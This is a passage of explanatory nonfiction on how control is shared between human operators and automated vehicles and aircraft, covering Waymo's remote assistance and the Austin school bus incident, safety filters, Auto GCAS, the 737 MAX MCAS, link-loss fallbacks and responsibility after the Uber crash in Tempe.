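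Markey also objects that half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Waymo answers that it trains them in local US road rules and that only agents in the US handle the most complex tasks, such as dealing with a collision. Because agents advise the cars rather than drive them, a hostile or badly trained agent could not steer thousands of cars. Such an agent could still give false answers, and the cars are protected from these only to the extent that the software can recognise them.

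Markey's objection about delay is weaker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. His office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. When a stationary car requests help identifying something, the agent takes seconds to look and respond, so another tenth of a second hardly matters. A bad connection that freezes the picture would matter much more. Zoox says its cars would not act on guidance based on an outdated picture if that guidance conflicted with reality.

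All seven companies gave some version of that assurance, and it is the claim Markey doubts most. If the vehicle always makes the final decision and rejects dangerous advice, the quality of the advice affects convenience more than safety. Waymo's account has some outside support. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme and confirmed that the agents' activities met an industry definition of remote assistance, meaning that they advise rather than drive. That finding does not show how often their advice is wrong. Markey had asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss that remote help had contributed to. Motional replied that it had none, and Waymo declined to answer, citing commercial confidentiality.

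### A school bus in Austin

In an emergency, the car's software decides alone. A Waymo car that hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica had been travelling at 17 mph and braked by itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board records that a remote agent in Michigan contacted the emergency services afterwards and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. No agent could have answered a question quickly enough to affect the collision, and Waymo does not claim that its agents help to avoid collisions.

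A case in Austin, Texas, five weeks before Waymo replied to Markey, is a better test. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, and Texas law required it to stop and stay stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

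The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo's description of its system is accurate in a narrow sense, since the onboard software was in control throughout and the agent did not steer the car or order it to go. But the car had already stopped, as the law required, and it drove on after the agent gave it wrong information. As with Fong's robot in the tall grass, whoever interprets the scene may largely determine what the vehicle does.

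The case also suggests a gap in the assurance that the software rejects bad advice. The software can check a suggested path against its own sensors and wait if a cyclist is in the way. Checking a human's answer to a factual question is much harder, because the software requests help when it cannot determine the fact confidently itself. The road past the bus may have been clear, so a collision check might have found nothing wrong. The danger came from children who might step out, which is why the law protects the whole area around a stopped bus.

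The car might have stayed where it was if its software had weighed the agent's answer against its own estimate. Suppose the software had put the chance of active signals at 90 per cent and the agent was right 98 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance would still have been about 16 per cent, far too high for driving past a school bus. The software could then have asked a second agent or waited for the bus to leave. Waymo did not explain in its reply to Markey how its software weighs such an answer, and the investigators have not published the software's estimate for the bus.

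The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The agent may have misread a clear picture, or the picture may not have shown the lights and stop arms well. One of Fong's volunteers had complained that "Can I drive through?" was hard to answer because the picture did not mark what the robot was asking about. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. Pressure to answer quickly could also contribute to errors, although the NTSB's account gives no evidence that it did here.

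Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. The agent's location makes a missing US licence less likely, since Waymo describes the foreign licences as an arrangement for its overseas staff. An ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds could not explain the agent's answer, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved. Markey also asks why the car followed unsafe guidance, which is the important question.

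Wrong answers from agents may explain only a few of Waymo's problems with school buses. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's cars had received at least two dozen violations in Austin by January for passing school buses improperly. Waymo responded that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, whom the school district had caught in violation more than 10,000 times a year. In its account of 12 January, the NTSB describes an agent's part in one incident but does not indicate how many others began with a car asking an agent a question.

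Waymo had updated its software by mid-November 2025 so that its cars would stay stopped, and then issued a formal recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the update. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator therefore began to examine whether the remedy was adequate for 2,895 vehicles. On East Oltorf Street, the car stopped correctly but an agent then gave it the wrong answer, so an update that helps cars recognise buses would not have been enough. Waymo would also have to change how the software responds when an agent answers "No", or how agents decide on that answer.

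### A power failure in San Francisco

A shared problem can affect a whole fleet, unlike a single wrong answer, which affects one car. In December 2025, a major power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that this confused Waymo's robotaxis, which froze and blocked other cars. They do not say how many cars asked for help or how long the cars waited, so we cannot tell from their account how much of the blockage came from a queue for agents and how much from the software itself.

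Such a queue could form when many cars need help at once. Suppose 600 cars normally need help once every 20 minutes, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. That makes 30 requests a minute, while 70 agents could answer 140. If the traffic lights fail, each car asks for help at every dark junction, which it reaches 90 seconds after leaving the last one. If no car had to wait for an agent, the fleet would send 300 requests a minute. The agents can still answer only 140, so each car waits more than two minutes at every junction before an agent is free. The traffic behind it also has to wait, and may block other robotaxis that no longer need help.

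More agents would shorten the queue, but a company would have to keep them available for a rare event. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more, transfer work to another centre or take some robotaxis out of service. Reducing the fleet works well when requests for help build up gradually. In a sudden power failure, the cars are already on the road and may need help to leave it.

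The cars could also request help less often. Software that can treat a junction where the traffic lights are out as one where everyone stops and takes turns needs no agent in the ordinary case, but it then makes a decision that the company had previously thought worth checking. Alternatively, one agent could confirm that the lights at a junction are out, and the system could send that answer to every approaching car. Fong and colleagues had already suggested managing large numbers of robots in groups, because one person could not help each robot individually. Sharing answers would greatly reduce the agents' workload, but a mistake like the one in Austin could then send a whole line of cars past the bus.

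## Refusing, overriding and stopping

Designers can give the operator or the onboard software final authority over certain actions, so that one can stop the other's mistakes before they do harm. The software may refuse a command that would cause a crash, or the operator may have a switch that halts the vehicle whatever the software is doing. If neither can act, perhaps because the radio has failed, the vehicle needs a default action.

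### Safeguarded driving

In safeguarded driving, the vehicle obeys the operator unless a command would break a safety limit. Nomad's optional safeguard worked on this principle.

For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the usual test is whether it can still stop. It may keep going only if:

distance to the obstacle > v²/(2b) + v·t

A vehicle's stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2b), where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes take effect, and b is the deceleration. The vehicle covers v·t during the delay. It then slows steadily to zero over v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b). At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 m/s², it travels 5 metres during the delay and 10 metres while braking, or 15 metres in total.

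At twice the speed, the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop, because the braking distance quadruples. If wet grass halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second needs 25 metres, and a safeguard set for dry ground will intervene 10 metres too late. The software also has to allow for the time between tests. If it tests ten times a second, the vehicle travels another metre between tests, so on dry ground the software has to start braking with 16 metres left.

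Software that refuses to drive any closer to a wall can still let the operator turn away or reverse. If the safeguard mistakes tall grass for an obstacle, the operator can switch it off, but that also removes its protection against real obstacles. A narrower override, which covers one obstacle or a few metres and then expires, leaves less time for another mistake while the protection is off. Perseverance's planners did something similar when they relaxed a protection for a single drive.

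### The nearest safe command

A safety filter replaces a dangerous command with the permitted command closest to it, so the operator keeps as much of the original choice as possible. Engineers often define "permitted" with a control barrier function. This is a number, h, that measures the safety margin. It is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

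rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

The constant α sets how cautious the filter is. The fastest the margin may shrink is proportional to how much of it is left, so the vehicle has to approach the limit more and more slowly.

Suppose a slow robot can change its speed almost instantly, h is its distance from a line one metre in front of a wall, and α is 0.5 per second. The filter limits the robot's approach speed to 4 metres per second when h is 8 metres, 2 metres per second when h is 4 metres, and 0.5 metres per second when h is 1 metre. An operator who commands 3 metres per second notices nothing until h falls to 6 metres, after which the filter gradually slows the robot. A heavier vehicle can't slow down instantly, so the designer must also subtract its stopping distance from h.

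The filter changes the operator's command only as much as necessary. If the margin is 4 metres and the operator commands 3 metres per second forwards and 1 metre per second to the right, the filter reduces the forward speed to 2 metres per second and leaves the rightward speed unchanged. Averaging the command with a planner's command to stop would have halved both speeds.

The filter also handles the boulder case in which linear blending failed. The vehicle had to steer at least 17 degrees to either side, so an operator steering 20 degrees left gets exactly that, whichever side a planner would have preferred. An operator steering 5 degrees left gets 17 degrees left, because the nearest safe turn to the right is 22 degrees away. But if the operator steers straight at the middle, both sides are equally close, and a slight hand tremor could switch the vehicle from one to the other. Some filters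 would stop the vehicle in front of the boulder. The designer has to add a rule for this case that determines which way the vehicle goes.

Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues apply the same idea to city driving in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*. Their planner repeatedly computes a safe path that deviates as little as possible from the human's inputs. A filter cannot prevent a crash once every available command leads to one, so it has to intervene while a safe command still exists, which may be before the operator sees any danger.

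### The MIT co-pilot

Sterling Anderson and Karl Iagnemma of MIT built a driving co-pilot on the observation that people pick out a region where it is safe to drive and move freely inside it, rather than following an exact line. *Constraint-Based Planning and Control for Safe, Semi-Autonomous Operation of Vehicles* (Anderson, Karumanchi and Iagnemma, 2012) describes how the software finds such a region.

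The software first divides the ground between the obstacles into triangles. A chain of neighbouring triangles from the vehicle to the far edge of the sensed area forms a corridor. The software scores each corridor by how long and narrow it is and how sharply it bends, so it may rank a longer corridor higher if it leaves the driver more room. It then predicts the most stable manoeuvre that would keep the vehicle inside the corridor. If even that would bring the front tyres close to sliding sideways, the software rates the threat as high.

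The system combines the driver's steering with the software's in a linear blend, and the level of threat sets the software's share. The driver has less control as the room for error shrinks, and none once even the safest manoeuvre approaches the limit of stability. In one test with a simulated driver who never turned the wheel, the vehicle steered around the first obstacle and then ricocheted off the edge of the next, because the software only kept it inside the corridor and left the rest of the steering to the driver.

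Anderson (2013), in *Constraint-Based Navigation for Safe, Shared Control of Ground Vehicles*, tested the co-pilot with 20 people who drove a Kawasaki utility vehicle remotely from inside a building. They had to cross a grassy field through five rows of barrels as fast as possible. The video reached them half a second late and froze at random for up to two seconds. They also had to press a button whenever a warning light turned red. The drivers made 1,200 runs, of which 960 counted, with and without the co-pilot and in random order:

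| Average per run | Without co-pilot | With co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Speed | 1.36 m/s | 1.72 m/s |
| Time to cross | 47.0 s | 35.4 s |
| Reaction time to the light | 0.78 s | 0.69 s |

Collisions fell by about 73 per cent on these averages, though the thesis's abstract and *Experimental Performance Analysis of a Homotopy-Based Shared Autonomy Framework* (Anderson, Walker and Iagnemma, 2014) give 78 per cent. Light brushes against barrels fell by only 44 per cent. Anderson attributes the difference mainly to a blind spot of about three metres around the vehicle, where the software had to estimate the barrels' positions from earlier laser scans.

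Drivers felt 12 per cent more in control with the co-pilot, although it did an average of 43 per cent of the steering in the runs where it also showed them what it was doing. Anderson attributes this to the freedom drivers had within the corridor, since the software blocked only moves they presumably didn't want to make. The vehicle may also have felt easier to control because it hit fewer barrels. Either way, a driver's sense of control is a poor guide to who is steering. In *Mechanical engineers develop an 'intelligent co-pilot' for cars* (MIT News, 2012), Anderson said that people who didn't know the system was on would probably just think they were talented drivers. He acknowledged that beginners could overrate themselves and come to depend on the system.

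Anderson tried to tell drivers about the interventions by showing the corridor on the screen and turning the steering wheel with a motor. Together, these cues had no significant effect on collisions, and drivers steered more erratically. With the co-pilot on, the cues also slightly reduced confidence in the vehicle, possibly because drivers took the push on the wheel as an order.

The test is good evidence that an onboard safeguard can compensate for a bad video link. The software received its laser data directly, so the frozen picture didn't affect it. The test doesn't show how the co-pilot would perform in traffic, because the vehicle averaged only about six kilometres per hour with the co-pilot on, the barrels stood still, and a needless swerve on an empty field could do little harm.

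### Taking control from a fighter pilot

A ground vehicle can always stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so a system that takes control from the pilot must have a safe manoeuvre to perform. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and performs such a manoeuvre in the F-16 fighter. Pilots in tight turns can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, ground collisions account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

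Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that combines an aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the software waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

A simplified calculation shows how late that is. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height in the second it might take to roll level. A 5 g pull then leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards, so the aircraft follows a curve with a radius of about 1,020 metres and loses another 137 metres before it levels out. The software would therefore have to act about 240 metres above the ground. As in the stopping test, part of the distance is lost to delay and the rest to the manoeuvre.

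If the software acted at 500 metres instead, it would have more room for error but would interrupt pilots who were about to pull out by themselves. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interfering. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above preventing collisions. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, likewise requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. By waiting until a gentler recovery would fail, the software avoids most conflicts with a pilot who is still flying the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system performed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests.

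The system entered service in late 2014. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The software rolled it upright. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the student's later meeting with the squadron that had tested the system.

In JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*, a Lockheed Martin executive gave the latest published count of at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. Cases where the pilot was unconscious are convincing, because the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed. But the count excludes needless pull-ups and comes from organisations that built or sold the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying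 into terrain. Other air forces seem persuaded. Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

Terrain is unusually well suited to a machine veto because it doesn't move, the software can store it in advance, and the aircraft can always escape by climbing. Preventing collisions between aircraft is harder because each needs information about where the other is going. AFRL had developed a combined system for both dangers and tested it in flight by 2017, but the Air Force still lacked a suitable data link to share that information between aircraft.

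### A false reading on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It relied on a vane on the side of the nose to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the vane's reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

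The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the active vane read about 21 degrees too high from the start, so MCAS pushed the nose down during a normal climb. The captain raised it with the electric switches on the control column, which interrupted MCAS, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released them. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

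The pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor that moves the tail. Another Lion Air crew had used them to save the same aircraft the day before it crashed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of Flight 610 had to recognise the problem from its effects while several other warnings were going off. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the motor from pushing the nose down, but this did not stop MCAS. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and used the cutoff switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure made the tail extremely hard to move with the hand wheel. They appear to have restored the power to get the motor's help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

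Auto GCAS and the original MCAS could both move an aircraft against the pilot's input, but they did so under very different conditions:

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Position, aircraft performance and stored terrain | One vane |
| When it acts | Just before impact | Whenever the vane reads too high in manual flight with the flaps up |
| How long it acts | One recovery | Repeatedly, while the reading stays high |
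| Result of a false alarm | An unwanted climb | An unwanted dive |

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and its strength is limited so that the pilots can counter it with the control column alone.

### When a machine veto is defensible

Inagaki and Sheridan's argument for braking without the driver's consent depends on the machine usually being right. The 737 MAX shows that the harm it can do when it is wrong matters just as much. If C is the loss from a needless intervention and L is the loss from failing to intervene, the machine should act only if the probability of danger is above:

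C / (C + L)

If an unwanted climb counts as a harm of 1 and a crash as 1,000, intervening is worthwhile when the probability that it is needed is above about 0.1 per cent. If the intervention can also cause a crash, the two harms are equal and the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A single faulty vane can't justify that much confidence, particularly after the pilots have countered MCAS twenty times. Their resistance was evidence that the software might be wrong, but the original MCAS did not use it.

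A software veto is easiest to defend when a false alarm does little damage and the software has independent ways of checking its evidence. If two sensors disagree, the software can detect a fault but can't identify which sensor is faulty, so it can only switch itself off. That is acceptable if a person can manage without it, as 737 pilots can without MCAS. A safeguard that has to keep working needs a third source of evidence, such as a map or another kind of sensor.

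The software should also wait as long as it safely can so the human can act first, then do no more than the danger requires and hand control back. The human needs to know that the safeguard exists and how to override it, at least when the software could cause a disaster on its own. An override may be an alert pilot's only protection when an aircraft has a faulty sensor, though an unconscious pilot can't use one.

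The hardest cases are those in which people legitimately disagree about the danger. For example, a rover's operators might accept a small risk of tipping over to reach an important rock, but a fixed tilt limit would prevent them from making that choice. Software can enforce limits that everyone accepts, such as those that prevent an accidental collision with a mountain, but a person should be able to change a limit that trades risk against reward.

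### The operator's last word

The simplest way for a human operator to override the software is an emergency stop. It should cut power or apply the brakes through a circuit separate from the onboard computer, because a faulty computer may never pass the command to the brakes. In a moving vehicle, it usually has to provide controlled braking as well, since switching off the motors alone would leave the vehicle rolling.

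Stopping takes longer when the operator is far from the vehicle. Suppose the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach a remote operator, the operator needs one second to react, and the command takes another quarter of a second to return. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle covers 15 metres before it starts to brake and another 10 while braking, for a total of 25 metres, compared with 15 for the onboard safeguard. If the picture freezes for two seconds just as a hazard appears, as it could in Anderson's trials, the total grows to 45 metres.

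That calculation also assumes that the operator is watching the vehicle, but an operator waiting for requests from forty cars is rarely watching any particular one. A remote emergency stop works better when a problem develops slowly, as when a car is heading for a closed road, than when a child runs into the street.

An override can fail because the person who needs it isn't the operator. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) describes a robotaxi that stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way by hand. A police officer can legally order a driver to move, but a driverless car may not recognise the officer's gestures, and reaching its remote staff takes time. The vehicle also needs some way to establish who is giving the order, so that it doesn't obey anyone who waves at it.

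### When the link fails

A vehicle can't be told by radio that its radio has failed, so engineers have the control station send a short signal at regular intervals, and the vehicle stops if the signal ceases. The TEAM vehicles had a reflex of this kind. The station keeps sending the signal when the operator releases the joystick, so the vehicle can distinguish a released joystick from a lost link.

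The designer still has to choose how many missing signals in a row count as a failure. Suppose the station sends ten signals a second and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. If the vehicle stops after two missing signals in a row, it will stop needlessly about 3.6 times an hour. If it waits for three, needless stops fall to about one every 28 hours, and at 10 metres per second it travels only one metre further before reacting. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when the vehicle passes behind a building, so it may have to wait longer than this calculation suggests.

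What the vehicle should do next depends on where it is. A rover on Mars can usually stop and wait for the next plan. An underwater robot without a cable can drop a weight and float to the surface. A drone can circle, land or fly back to its starting point. For automated road vehicles, SAE's standard J3016 calls the goal a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The manoeuvre used to reach it is a "minimal risk manoeuvre".

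Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They point out that the least risky option available may still be too dangerous.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

Stopping in a straight line is the easiest response to program, because the vehicle needs no information about its surroundings. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link on a city street and brakes with another car behind it. They judged that response unsafe under their assumptions.

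A remotely driven car that brakes hard when it loses its link can be hit from behind. For example, two cars are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, 15 metres apart. The first loses its link and brakes at 8 m/s², stopping in about 12 metres. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², stopping in 37 metres, so the gap would have to be at least 25 metres to avoid a crash. If the first car brakes at only 3 m/s², the second gets no more than about seven metres closer and they don't collide. But the first car then needs 32 metres of clear road, which the remote driver can no longer see.

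One remedy, the free corridor method, applies the stopping test to a failed link. The remotely driven car must keep enough empty road ahead that it can always brake without guidance. The method doesn't prevent a pedestrian from stepping into the corridor after the link fails, or help if the car stops on a level crossing.

A vehicle can still cause harm after it stops. Tandon and colleagues collected incidents in which robotaxis halted in traffic lanes and blocked buses, trams or emergency vehicles. In 2023, around ten stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked narrow streets. In Austin, several pulled over in bad weather and partly blocked a ramp. A large power failure in San Francisco had the same effect in 2025. These cases come from news reports, hearings and public records, so they don't show how often such problems occur, and nobody can count the crashes that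 stopping prevented.

Moving to a safer place can do more harm than staying stopped. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres underneath it. The car did the additional harm when it moved again, although Tandon and colleagues attribute that harm to a sudden stop. Its software followed a generally sensible rule, to clear the lane after a collision, but had not detected that the woman was trapped under the car.

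Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to recognise gestures and spoken instructions, and to accept more guidance from people, both nearby and remote. A bystander shouting "stop" might have helped the woman in San Francisco. But remote guidance needs a working link, so it can't be the only protection against losing that link.

### Remote operation only where the vehicle can stop alone

Using remote operators to take automated vehicles beyond the conditions their software can handle, as companies often suggest, leaves no reliable fallback if the link fails. Brettin and colleagues, one of whom works for the remote-driving company Vay, give the example of a roadworks site that a car's software can't drive through. A remote operator takes over, but the link fails halfway through the site. The operator can no longer steer, and the software wasn't designed for these conditions, so neither can reliably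 bring the car to a safe stop among the workers.

Adding a second network reduces the risk but can't remove it, because the vehicle's maker doesn't control the phone masts or how many other people are using them. Other researchers have proposed choosing routes with good coverage, or driving more slowly where coverage is weak. Both make a failure less likely or less severe, but neither specifies what the vehicle will do when one occurs.

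Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only in conditions where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre unaided, using a dedicated onboard system. These conditions would form its operational design domain, the engineering term for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The onboard system could be simpler than one that drives all the time, because it would not have to interpret temporary signs and find the diverted lane to cross the roadworks. To stop there, it would mainly have to detect people and vehicles nearby and choose a place that endangers none of them. That is still difficult, but engineers can test it without having to prove that a mobile network never fails.

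Official rules are moving in a similar direction. The British guidance BSI Flex 1886 calls for vehicles to have enough self-driving ability to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre safely when the link fails, and describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios". Germany's new regulation on remotely driven vehicles also requires a minimal risk manoeuvre, but doesn't specify in detail how it must work.

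The proposal would make remote operators less useful in the places where companies most want them. If a car can't stop safely by itself in the roadworks, the operator would not be allowed to drive it in, even with a perfect connection at the entrance. The company would have to improve the car's ability to stop there, reroute it, or send someone to drive it through from the driver's seat.

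## Who answers for a shared decision

When a person and a vehicle's software both influence an action that causes harm, courts and regulators have to decide who should be held responsible. The person who gave the last command is usually the easiest to identify, but may have had little control over the outcome.

### Responsibility, authority and ability

The rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, extends an argument by David Woods and other researchers on human error, who had linked only responsibility and authority. Ability includes having enough time and information as well as skill. Every way of dividing control can break the rule:

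| Arrangement | How it can break the rule |
|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The operator has full authority over the steering, but a frozen picture removes the ability to use it |
| Blending | The operator answers for the path, although the machine's share outweighs anything the operator does |
| Switching | The person becomes responsible for the driving before understanding the situation |
| Requests for help | An adviser takes the blame for a movement that the software chose |
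| Machine veto | The software has authority to overrule people, but only a faulty sensor to guide it |

Designers sometimes break the rule knowingly. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, the car could take over in an emergency if the driver had no time to react. The driver could still override the car because the law required it, even though the driver was the less able of the two at that moment.

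HAVEit's designers also guarded against the software handing over control while the driver still believed the software was driving. The software gave up control only after a clear sign that the driver had taken it, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal.

The rule reduces an operator's responsibility for an accident the operator could not prevent. It doesn't pass that responsibility to the software, which cannot be held accountable. The next people to consider are those who decided what the operator could see and do, usually employees of the company that built or ran the vehicle.

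### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's own records:

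| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser scanner detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
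| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicts a bicycle in the car's path, can no longer steer around it, and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car starts to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk unless it had tracked them continuously as pedestrians.

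Uber programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard and Vasquez was supposed to take over, but she got no alert when the delay began. If the braking the software was allowed to use could not prevent a collision after the delay, it would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not brake as hard as it could to lessen the impact.

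When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from its speed in about 21 metres. If the car had started braking then, and the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, it would have hit her at roughly 14 mph instead of 39.

Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because Uber also limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking. Within those limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. By then a person could hardly have reacted in time, so only the car's own systems, which Uber had restricted, could have helped.

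Vasquez could have prevented the crash a few seconds earlier. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds when she looked up, one second before impact.

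*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. This is a good objection to relying on a person in the last second, but it is much weaker for the seconds before, when Vasquez had time to act without any prompt from the software.

### What investigators found and whom prosecutors charged

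The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

Uber had removed several protections that might have made up for an inattentive operator. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving because their radar might interfere with Uber's. Simulations by Volvo suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Earlier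 that evening, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and kept Volvo's systems on. It also installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. These changes show that Uber could have done more to support its operators, though later improvements don't prove that its earlier conduct was criminal.

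The criminal case was narrower than the investigation. In a letter of 4 March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office did not explain why. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

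US law keeps NTSB reports out of civil claims for damages. The NTSB also does not assign blame, so its list of contributing causes doesn't establish that Uber committed a crime. But the investigation does show that people who were not in the car made many of the decisions behind the crash months before it happened.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the human operator can absorb the blame despite having had limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish emphasises that this can happen without anyone planning to use the operator as a scapegoat.

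One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for the level of cooling water, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Managers had also decided against shutting down the reactor to deal with a pipe that had caused problems for weeks. The operators did make the accident worse, but blaming only them leaves out the people who determined what information they had.

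Elish opens her paper with the Tempe crash, which fits her idea less well. Vasquez had more than nominal control, since braking a few seconds earlier would probably have saved Herzberg. She had also accepted a clear duty and received training for it, and Uber's rules banned phone use. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road (Newsday, 2023).

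The argument behind that remark is that a person can fairly be held to a duty if they knowingly accept it, are able to perform it and choose to do something else. The argument depends heavily on whether the duty was realistic, because people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Vasquez's lawyer told the court that an accident was only a matter of time once Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

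Attention that drifts during a dull task is a predictable weakness that an employer should plan for. Deciding to start a television programme, however, is much more under the person's control, although boredom makes it more tempting. Vasquez's lawyers disputed this account. According to Newsday, they said she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone while the programme played on the passenger seat. If so, her employer's own tools may have added to the distraction.

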